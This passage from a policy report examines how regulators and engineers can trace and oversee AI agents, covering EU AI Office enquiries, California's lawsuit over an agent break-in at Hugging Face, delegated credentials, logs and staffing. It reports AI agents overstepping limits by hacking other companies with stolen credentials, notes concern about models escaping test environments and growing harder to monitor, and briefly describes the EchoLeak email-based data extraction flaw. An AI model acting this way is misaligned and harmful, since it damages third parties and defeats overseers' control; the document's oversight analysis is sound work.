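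The Commission's position that duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement would cover models that a company later releases. The position is less convincing for a model that is never released, because product law has no obvious starting point for a product that never reaches the market. SB 53 covers internal use, but its threshold for harm, unlike the EU law's, excludes the same incidents. A developer's unreleased model could therefore hack a foreign company without the developer clearly having to tell either authority.

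### The AI Office's enquiries and California's lawsuit

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the duty to report had already applied for a year, and any unlawful failure to report the RubyGems or wiki incidents could have continued past 2 August.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models also covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot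 break out of.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office still depends on the developers for the number of incidents, because only they can count incidents on their own computers.

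The Commission has not opened formal proceedings, although some headlines from October call this an investigation. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing proceedings and could start them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3 percent of a company's annual turnover.

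Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let the Commission proceed without proving that the break-in was a serious incident. The dispute over Article 2(8), which exempts research, would remain, and OpenAI and Anthropic will probably raise it early. A court ruling on the exemption would be more useful to other regulators than the fine.

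California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit is consistent with the view of the officials who said that OpenAI owed the state no report, because a company can fail to take proper precautions without triggering a duty to report. California's main response to the year's best-known incident was this lawsuit, filed four months after the attack.

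The White House has also demanded immediate disclosure. Hoefer writes that the White House's new AI task force assigned a defence official to design a process for developers to report incidents to the federal government. Federal agencies published guidance on incident response around the same time, but companies do not have to follow it.

### Evidence for duties on developers and its limits

In most of these cases, one company developed the model, ran the agent and held the logs. The many-hands problem was therefore least severe, but disclosure was still slow. OpenAI did not need a supplier's permission to write to the Australian government, and no foreign tool operator was withholding the Philadelphia tip from Anthropic. The delays came from weak detection, poor internal communication and companies' wish to finish investigating before telling anyone.

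This strongly supports placing more duties on developers, including some that begin before release. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, and independent investigators to examine sufficiently serious cases. A near-miss rule could have covered the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing. Such a rule would also produce many reports about trivial events, so regulators would have to define a near miss more carefully than the Act defines a serious incident.

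The cases are much less informative about agents in commercial use. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, some of which no model had ever solved, so the frequency of break-ins in such tests can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would break into systems. Known cases are also a biased sample. A hacked company tends to look for the attacker, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't pursue the matter. Companies that investigate themselves and publish the results will also be overrepresented.

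Responsibility would also be harder to assign. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's guidelines on incidents with high-risk systems for assuming that a single system is at fault. That assumption suits a test in one company's data centre, but not the case of the recruitment agent, whose error passed through several companies' systems.

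The Brazilian applicant's rejection might fit the Act's definition of a serious incident better than the attack on Hugging Face. If losing Portuguese degrees amounts to unlawful discrimination, the agent has contributed to a breach of EU rules protecting a fundamental right, and its Irish provider may have to report this once the high-risk duties apply. But the provider would first have to learn that the degrees were missing, and a blank database field doesn't trigger a security alert like the one OpenAI needed to discover 700 agents attacking another company.

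## Technical designs for identifying and tracing agents

In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim and OpenAI each held half of the evidence, and the maintainers of RubyGems had to wait months for a likely explanation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such evidence is hard to combine. The operator of the attacked service can see the traffic, but nothing in it identifies the account behind the agent. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to customer accounts, but can't tell which session caused the damage.

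Researchers have proposed several ways to connect such records. Companies use only parts of these designs, most of which predate the incidents.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The main proposals go back to three measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen, so that software or a person can stop them. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

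Chan and colleagues focused on agents in use because customers add tools and instructions after release. One of their examples is an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates and makes the final hiring decision. The worst effects of bias in such agents might show up only in a comparison of many companies.

An identifier can be as simple as an extra line in the header of a request to a website. It may link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, goals, past incidents and the people responsible for it. Not everyone needs to see the whole card. A bank may have to know who the user is, while a job applicant may only need a reference number for a complaint.

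Monitoring software works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. It can also combine data from several agents, for instance to find prices that move together in a way that suggests collusion. The software can check data without storing it, which protects users' privacy but leaves no record to investigate afterwards.

Chan and colleagues called for more research on whether the measures are feasible and how to limit their side effects, rather than for immediate adoption.

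### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes identifiers part of a larger plan. It compares the plan to traffic lights and speed cameras, which change the road for everyone, rather than to driver training, which changes the driver.

The plan has three functions. The first is attribution, which connects actions and claims to a particular agent or person. It relies on identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company as a number plate ties a car to its keeper, and certification, in which somebody vouches for facts such as the agent's level of autonomy. The second is to shape how agents interact. For example, a website could have a separate entrance for agents and close it during an attack without shutting out human customers. The third is to detect and remedy harm through incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an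 agent's actions.

Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that can return an agent's work to an earlier saved state. But after a wrongful rejection, the German employer could only reopen the application. Easy rollbacks might also make users careless, because somebody else would bear the losses from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible as a remedy.

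Identifiers are harder to introduce than rollbacks because an identifier is useless until other companies recognise it, while a company benefits from rollbacks even if nobody else offers them. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature than the infrastructure for identifying agents.

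Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, co-wrote both papers as well as proposals on delegated credentials and incident logs, so the agreement among these works is only weak evidence that the approach is right.

### How an identifier and a delegated credential work

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a basic scheme in which the company that runs an agent assigns it a two-part identifier. All copies of the product share the first part, and the second is unique to one instance, which is a running copy with its own history, memory and tools. A new instance could begin when a user opens a new chat. If the user reloads an old chat, the instance would keep its identifier, because earlier incidents may help explain its behaviour. When several instances form a larger system, that system gets a new identifier linked to theirs.

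Each of the recruitment agent's hiring rounds could be a separate instance. The Irish firm could then distinguish the round that lost the degree from hundreds of others.

An identifier doesn't show whether anyone authorised the agent to act. To show this, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a delegated credential, a signed digital document in which a person gives an agent limited authority. The design builds on two common protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service access to data held by another, so that a calendar can read an airline booking, for example. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is.

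Under this scheme, a recruiter at the German employer would log in through an identity provider, a service that confirms who its users are, and register the agent there. The agent would then carry three small files, or tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the recruiter. The identity provider issues and signs it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits. The identity provider can confirm it because the recruiter registered the agent.
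- The delegation token states what the agent may do and until when. The recruiter signs it, and references to the other two tokens tie it to this recruiter and this agent.

When the agent contacts the Indian CV database, the database checks the signatures and the expiry date and confirms that the three tokens belong together. It also checks that the recruiter has not revoked the delegation and that the delegation covers a search. If any check fails, the database refuses the request, so the recruiter can cut off the agent by revoking one token. A service that seldom checks for revocations might keep serving the agent for a while, so an early expiry date is a useful precaution.

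Agents can also delegate authority to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the protocol, requires a service to check every step of the delegation. No agent may pass on more authority than it has, and the proposal recommends a time limit for each step. Suppose the recruitment agent has a second agent schedule the interviews, with permission only to read free times and create appointments. The email service would refuse to send a rejection from the second agent, although it would send the same email for the recruitment agent.

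These checks can reliably enforce limits on access to data and tools, such as a rule that an agent may read one folder but not another. They can't enforce a rule to reject only unqualified candidates, because somebody has to judge who is qualified. South and colleagues therefore propose basing permissions on what an agent can access. A language model would translate the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to approve. The employer could use such a rule to stop the agent from sending rejections without review. But if the employer had allowed unreviewed rejections, the agent would have passed every check when it rejected the Brazilian applicant.

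Stolen credentials are another weakness. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so a record of those credentials would have pointed to the wrong people. *OpenID Connect for Agents* advises against shared secrets such as passwords and recommends methods in which an agent proves that it holds a private key without sending the key.

### The power of those who issue credentials

Organisations that issue or certify identifiers would gain power over everyone who uses agents. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, users would face pressure to choose those companies, even ones that keep excessive logs or don't support the user's language. A dominant developer could also refuse to recognise its competitors' identifiers.

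The identity provider could also become a means of surveillance, since it may be able to track an agent across services. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which a service can check without always relying on one central provider. The agent's user would reveal only the facts a service needs. However, developers would still have to make functions such as revocation work at scale.

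Certifiers may also do their job badly. Chan and colleagues note that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them. One study found that certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

The issuer's location also matters. If American identity providers issued most agents' credentials, an order like the US export controls of June 2026 could stop a German company's agent even if it ran on a European model. Having several issuers in different countries would reduce this risk, as long as they recognised one another's credentials. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues mentions as a possible inspiration Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, so that small operators don't need to buy them from a large company.

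### Standards and tests

The parts of these designs have reached very different stages.

| Part of the design | Stage |
|---|---|
| A user gives one agent access to a service | In wide use |
| Short-lived credentials for running programs | In use, but without rules on permissions |
| Tracing through codes in text that the agent reads | Tested in experiments |
| Authority passed on through several agents | Drafts |
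| Identifiers that all companies recognise | Proposed |
| Common records for investigating incidents | Proposed |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the existing standards in April. They found that OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well, but no deployed standard verifies authority across several steps. Many companies don't use what is available. In a survey the paper cites, only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identity, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. If the Irish firm used one key for all its customers, the Indian database couldn't identify which employer had made a search.

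Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone can't close the remaining gaps. This seems too pessimistic about how agents pass authority to each other, a problem engineers are already working on. The conclusion is more convincing about agents' behaviour, because a valid credential can't guarantee what an unpredictable agent will do.

Much of the engineering takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. It was written by people at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name.

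*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate IETF draft, covers authority that passes through several agents and adds evidence of the user's consent. Liu, Zhu and their colleagues work at the Chinese company Alibaba and the American companies Cisco and Okta. Their cooperation makes it a little less likely that China and the United States will develop incompatible systems, but IETF drafts are working documents and nobody has to follow them.

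In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) outlined a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as still planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, continues to ask for more. A demonstration with several companies is needed to show whether their systems recognise one another's credentials.

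Chocron and colleagues describe a way to trace agents that doesn't require anyone to register them in advance. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive code in text that the agent will read, for example a reference number in a customer service message. The body then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs from a narrow period for the code, to find the session and the account behind it. In tests with agents whose owners weren't trying to hide, the method found the right session almost every time.

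The method works only if the host cooperates and keeps logs, and if the agent is still reading new text. It couldn't trace the Brazilian applicant's rejection after the hiring round had ended. It would be more useful against an agent that keeps sending unwanted messages or overloading a website.

### Agents that people run themselves

The tests by Chocron and colleagues leave out agents whose owners run an open-weight model on their own computers. No outside host keeps logs for these agents, and their owners can ignore an identifier scheme.

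Chan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of identifiers or logs. Banks and other services could require identifiers for risky actions. But a few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And a service can refuse unidentified agents only if it can tell them apart from people. For an agent on a private computer, reports from the people and companies it deals with may be the only evidence.

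Identifiers are therefore most useful for companies like the Irish firm, which want their customers' trust and have no reason to hide. Judging by the AI Agent Index, such companies make up a large part of the market. Identifiers are less useful against a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home.

### What a log must hold

To explain an incident, investigators need to know what the agent received, how it interpreted the information and what it did next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators expect an accident to have several causes. The Brazilian applicant's rejection had at least three: the database supplied an incomplete record, the model treated the blank field as a missing degree, and the Irish firm's software didn't check for empty fields.

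An activity log should contain the instructions to the agent, everything it read, its written reasoning, and its answers and actions, all with times and identifiers. The reasoning might show, for example, that the model took a blank entry to mean "no degree". Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

Investigators also need records of the system itself, including the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, their settings and a list of recent changes. If an agent scored a CV with the applicant's degree missing, for example, investigators could use these records to run the same CV again with the degree restored and see whether the score changes.

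Tool records are the easiest to overlook. They should show how the agent gained access to each tool, what the tool returned and any errors. In the example, the agent's log contains only a blank field, but the database's error record shows that the database software couldn't read a Portuguese course title. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin their legal compliance work with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. Investigators could use the same inventory to find out whose logs to request.

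Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email. They could name likely causes but couldn't confirm them, because the prompts, the model's reasoning and the design of the filters weren't public. The case shows why public reports are insufficient, but whether the full list of records would be enough is unknown, because nobody has tried the framework with complete confidential logs.

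Logs must also be kept long enough for people to bring claims. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. A rejected applicant in Germany has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, so the developer might delete its records before the claim arrives. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but that doesn't oblige the developer of the underlying model to do the same.

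Longer storage increases the risk of surveillance. An agent that handles somebody's email, calendar and purchases produces a log of that person's life. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) draw on a March workshop with 30 experts to propose layers of records with different access rules, and different storage periods for routine data and evidence. The Irish firm, for example, could let its analysts see how many candidates in each language appear to have no degree, and open individual CVs only after a complaint. These counts might reveal the fault without exposing anyone, but the remedies are still research proposals.

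Trade secrets require a similar compromise. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and basic facts, while developers keep the sensitive material for investigators who ask for it. In serious cases, investigators could examine the system at the developer's offices. The Irish firm would probably resist handing over its scoring method, because that is what it sells. Investigators could discover that the degree was missing without seeing the method, but they would need it to find out whether the blank field alone caused the low score.

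### Illustration: tracing one rejection

In the following invented trace, the Irish firm hosts the agent, all the logs still exist and the applicant has complained to the employer. In the last column, every party has also recorded the same identifier for the hiring round.

| Party | Log without a shared identifier | Log with a shared identifier |
|---|---|---|
| German employer | A low score and a rejection email | The same, plus the credential that allowed rejections without review |
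| Irish firm | A CV with an empty degree field | The same, plus a reference to the search that returned the CV |
| Californian developer | Thousands of requests from the Irish firm's account | The request that scored this CV and the model's reasoning |
| Indian database operator | Thousands of searches under one API key, and many error messages | The search, the original CV and the error message for the degree |
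| US calendar operator | Nothing about this applicant | Nothing about this applicant |

Without the identifier, the employer asks the Irish firm for an explanation. The firm finds the empty degree field but can't tell whether the applicant left it blank or the database lost the entry. It asks the Indian operator, who has to search a day's traffic by time, perhaps with clocks set to different time zones. If the operator gives up, the employer may conclude that the CV was incomplete.

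With the identifier, the operator can go directly to the search, compare the original CV with the record it sent, and see that the degree is missing from the record. More usefully, the operator can then look for the same error message elsewhere and warn every employer whose candidates the error affected, including those who never complained.

The identifier helps only if the operator recorded the error. If the operator's software left the field blank without an error message, the operator would have to notice the difference between the two records. The trace also begins with a complaint. Shared identifiers speed up an investigation but don't supply the ground truth that companies often lack.

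The law may also prevent a log from leaving the country. Suppose the CV database were in Shanghai. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. Article 48 of the GDPR restricts some disclosures from the EU, because it generally recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if an international agreement supports it.

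A shared identifier would let the Chinese operator search its own log and answer a narrow question, such as whether the original CV contained a degree. Chocron and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the host searches its own logs and returns only possible matches. But even a short answer to a German authority might count as providing data. The Irish firm might get the answer more easily because it is a customer, not an authority, although China's separate rules on exporting personal data could still apply. Its contract with the operator should therefore specify which questions the operator will answer, and how quickly.

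## Public authorities' monitoring of agents and proposals to extend it

In the invented trace, nobody searched the logs until the applicant complained. A public authority could look for such faults without waiting for a complaint, because it can demand records from many companies and compare them. The AI Act gives European authorities strong powers to do this, but they have few staff to use them, and for many agents no company has to collect the relevant information.

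### Post-market monitoring under the AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must pass on relevant information from their own monitoring. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, so the Act covers contact between agents to some extent.

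The Irish firm will need such a plan once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. A good plan would compare scores by language, country of degree and source of the CV, and it could reveal within weeks that Portuguese degrees were disappearing. A poor plan might track only crashes and customer satisfaction, and both measures could look excellent because the employers are happy with their shortlists. Article 72 requires monitoring proportionate to the technology and its risks, but it doesn't specify which figures to track.

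The firm keeps the results, and the authority does not receive data regularly. The authority can ask for the documentation and, with a reasoned request, for the logs that the firm controls. The firm has to contact the authority unprompted only in certain cases, chiefly after a serious incident. Even then, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the system's provider must investigate the incident but has no specific duty to report what it finds.

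The Code of Practice sets out separate monitoring for systemic-risk models. Signatories can collect feedback from users, open anonymous reporting channels, pay people who find flaws and study usage logs in ways that protect privacy. They also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. They notify the AI Office during training if they expect a model to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and they submit a report on the model by the time they release it. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

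An agent can change a lot in six months. Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default in Claude Code from one day to the next, and a customer can connect a new tool in minutes. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a report may be accurate when the authority receives it and still miss the effects that matter most in practice. They add that the Code requires "state of the art" evaluations, which regulators can hardly enforce without current information on what agents can do.

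Neither kind of monitoring covers a customer's losses from the office assistant with access to a bank account.

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists its three main powers: to demand documentation from developers, to commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and to impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation.

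The European Commission describes the year before as a period of technical dialogues in which the AI Office received information and discussed how providers could improve. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler found the AI Office "very cooperative" at that stage. He saw the process from the providers' side, as a lawyer whose firm represents them in the EU.

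The first formal requests, to more than 30 providers, followed on 24 August. Soares reports that the requests covered how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they carry out post-market monitoring. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents came later.

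The answers on post-market monitoring could give the AI Office its first broad comparison of how developers track their models after release. But a description of a developer's methods does not show what any particular agent has done.

The AI Office's most drastic option is to have a model recalled. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that it could do so "in extreme cases". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) considers this statement new. Like the US export order of June, a recall would also affect harmless products, so the Commission is unlikely to use it over a single agent. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees another weakness, which is that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggests that regulators clarify which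 safeguards they can require, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. Such a measure would suit agents much better than a recall.

People outside the companies can also alert the authorities. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on somebody else's model. The Irish firm could use the last channel if the Californian developer withheld documentation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also warn the AI Office about risks. None of these channels helps much if the people affected don't know anything has gone wrong.

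### Which authority supervises which agent

The AI Office doesn't supervise most of the agents that customers buy from smaller firms. The 2026 amendment still divides supervision between EU and national authorities but gives the AI Office a larger share. Digital Policy Alert dates the new powers to 2 August 2026.

| Agent | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| An agent from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
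| An agent that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| An agent that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other agents, such as the Irish firm's | National market surveillance authorities |

National authorities have strong powers under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers products in general. Gardhouse and colleagues mention unannounced inspections, the right to enter business premises and the right to take samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. The new Article 75a gives the AI Office some of these powers over agents whose provider also developed the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but the AI Office still depends on national authorities for physical coercion, such as forcing entry to premises.

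In some circumstances, an authority can also ask third parties to restrict access to the interface through which customers reach an AI system. If an agent's foreign provider ignored the authority's letters, the authority might still persuade the European company hosting the agent to disconnect it.

Supervising a model and an agent from the same developer together makes sense, because staff can trace a fault from one to the other. But suppose the Californian developer also sells its own recruitment agent, and a flaw in its model affects both this agent and the Irish firm's. The AI Office might learn about the flaw from the developer, while a German authority received complaints about the Irish product. The two would have to share this information before either knew how far the problem extended.

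Some national authorities may not be ready for this. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had done so. The figure is from a European Parliament briefing, cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Other EU laws divide oversight further. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who thinks the AI Act and the Digital Services Act can support each other and that the main gap is between the teams that enforce them. She recommends that these teams connect their risk assessments, which would require no new law.

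### Staff and pay

Published staff numbers are hard to compare because they cover different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models.

| Date | Group | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Whole AI Office | 125, with a target of 140 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Unit that evaluates models | 36 | Stan |
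| Summer 2026 | Both enforcement units | 71 | Politis |
| September 2026 | AI safety unit | About 40 | Uuk, citing the *New York Times* |
| During 2027 | Both enforcement units | About 40 more | Politis |

The AI Office has six units, some of which promote AI or fund research, so the fall from 125 to 71 is not a cut. McNeil mentions 38 additional people, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported a plan for 53 in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. These announcements probably overlap with the 40 posts expected in 2027, so adding them together would exaggerate the growth.

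The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have called for 160 by 2030 in an open letter. It predicts that enforcement until then will be selective and driven by complaints. Enforcement driven by complaints would be poorly suited to faults whose victims don't complain.

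METR offers a useful comparison for how many staff the AI Office's safety unit needs, though no formula gives the right number. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The safety unit is only slightly larger, and it also has to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and the paperwork of more than 30 providers.

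Pay makes it harder for the AI Office to hire. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for its senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. Leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, and some roles exceed $724,000 before any shares. The company figures come partly from websites where employees report their own salaries. EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, though still large. A public body can pay more, as the UK institute does.

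Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* adds that recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Gardhouse and colleagues also find no clear plan for how the AI Office will get the computing power to test advanced models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

### Pooling reports and monitoring continuously

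The least burdensome proposal is the central pool of information that Gardhouse and colleagues recommend. It would combine what authorities already receive under the Act, including incident reports, model reports and registrations. A central team could then notice, for example, that three national authorities had each received one odd report about agents built on the same model. Companies would have no new duties, although authorities would need a common format and strict protection for trade secrets. The main weakness is that the pool could hold only what companies had noticed and reported, whether by choice or obligation.

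Gardhouse and colleagues also favour "ongoing visibility" over one-off reports. Authorities would need current information on how agents behave in use, but agents produce too much data for officials to read. Anthropic's study of its customers' agents used a sample of nearly a million tool calls, and 71 officials could not read even that sample. Reading everything would also amount to surveillance of the people whose emails and CVs the agents handle.

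Summary counts would be more practical and would also protect privacy. The Irish firm might send its authority weekly counts of the agent's runs, the times a person interrupted it and the errors from each tool, and the authority would ask for logs only if a count rose sharply. Even this would be too much to require for every agent on the market, so lawmakers would have to choose the uses that justify it.

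*Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a Brookings Institution article by Signé and Yee Amezaga, discusses what practical oversight of agents should look like. According to Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese digest of the article with added comments, the central questions are what the system did, why it had permission to do it and who is responsible. Huxiu accepts that narrow permissions, logs and human confirmation reduce risk. But an agent can still take an unexpected path within its permissions, and software that checks actions as they happen relies on rules written in advance. Huxiu also suggests writing the jurisdiction into an agent's authorisation. Such a limit works like a list of approved countries, and an authority could check it without reading anybody's data.

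### Registers and supervised trials

An authority must know that agents exist before it can monitor them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop with Brookings in Paris, calls for standardised agent identifiers and registries of models. The AI Act already provides for an EU database in which providers of high-risk systems must register before selling them. The public cannot see parts of it, including entries on policing and migration.

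A public register of agents would go further. It could list each product's provider, model, tools and countries of sale, along with a contact for complaints. After a fault in the CV database, authorities, journalists and researchers could use the register to find every recruitment agent that relied on that database.

However, the register would quickly go out of date, because an agent's tools can change during a single task and a company can start thousands of copies in an afternoon. Registering products rather than copies would keep the work manageable, but the entry would not include the permissions a particular customer had granted. Fraudsters would not register. Authorities would therefore use the register mainly as a directory when they already suspect a problem.

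Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends that governments gather evidence before writing detailed rules, and sets out 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones. It also recommends sandboxes and testbeds, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Regulators would see full logs from real trials and learn how agents normally behave, which they need to know to spot deviations. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act introduces new sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

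Companies volunteer for sandboxes, though, and careful ones are more likely to apply. A trial in one German personnel department might also not have revealed the missing degrees if no Brazilian had applied for a job there. The proposal's advice to delay prescriptive rules seemed safer when few companies used agents, because waiting could do less harm.

### Thresholds for settings with many agents

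Some risks appear only when agents from different companies interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives conflict, collusion and adversarial influence as examples. It proposes testing how agents interact with other systems before release, and monitoring them continuously afterwards, with automatic containment that can react as fast as the agents do. It also wants incidents reported before they grow into wider failures, and would use liability, insurance and procurement rules to encourage this.

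Authorities can't supervise every interaction between agents, so they need a threshold above which oversight begins. The number of agents is easy to understand but a poor measure, because twenty agents that set fuel prices in one city are more worrying than ten thousand that each book one restaurant table. Better measures might be the share of a market that agents control, the money they can move without approval, or the number that depend on the same model.

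The memo draws lessons from financial markets. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The rule works because exchanges can see the prices and stop the trades. Agents that negotiate by email have no exchange, so no authority could tell when a threshold had been crossed or enforce a pause. Thresholds are therefore more promising on platforms where one operator sees all the traffic, such as an online marketplace or a payment network.

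### Coordinated action against cascading failures

*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes how one failure can spread through five levels: harm to an individual, business disruption, and then effects on society, national security and international stability. Mohanty, who led the writing of India's AI governance guidelines, illustrates this with a case in retail banking.

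Longer tasks are also riskier. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the risk as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is a good approximation for short tasks. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the probability of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 9.6 percent for 10 steps, close to the 10 percent from multiplication, but 63 percent for 100 steps, where multiplication would give 100 percent. Real agents reduce the risk by noticing and correcting some of their mistakes, but they also increase it by building on earlier errors.

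Mohanty recommends six measures. Risk assessments should account for cascades, supported by incident reports and benchmarks. Leading developers and major deployers should make voluntary commitments, which independent bodies would verify and certify. AI safety institutes should lead work on standards for identifying agents, and developers should make agents observable by design. The remaining two measures would give users more control and increase government coordination.

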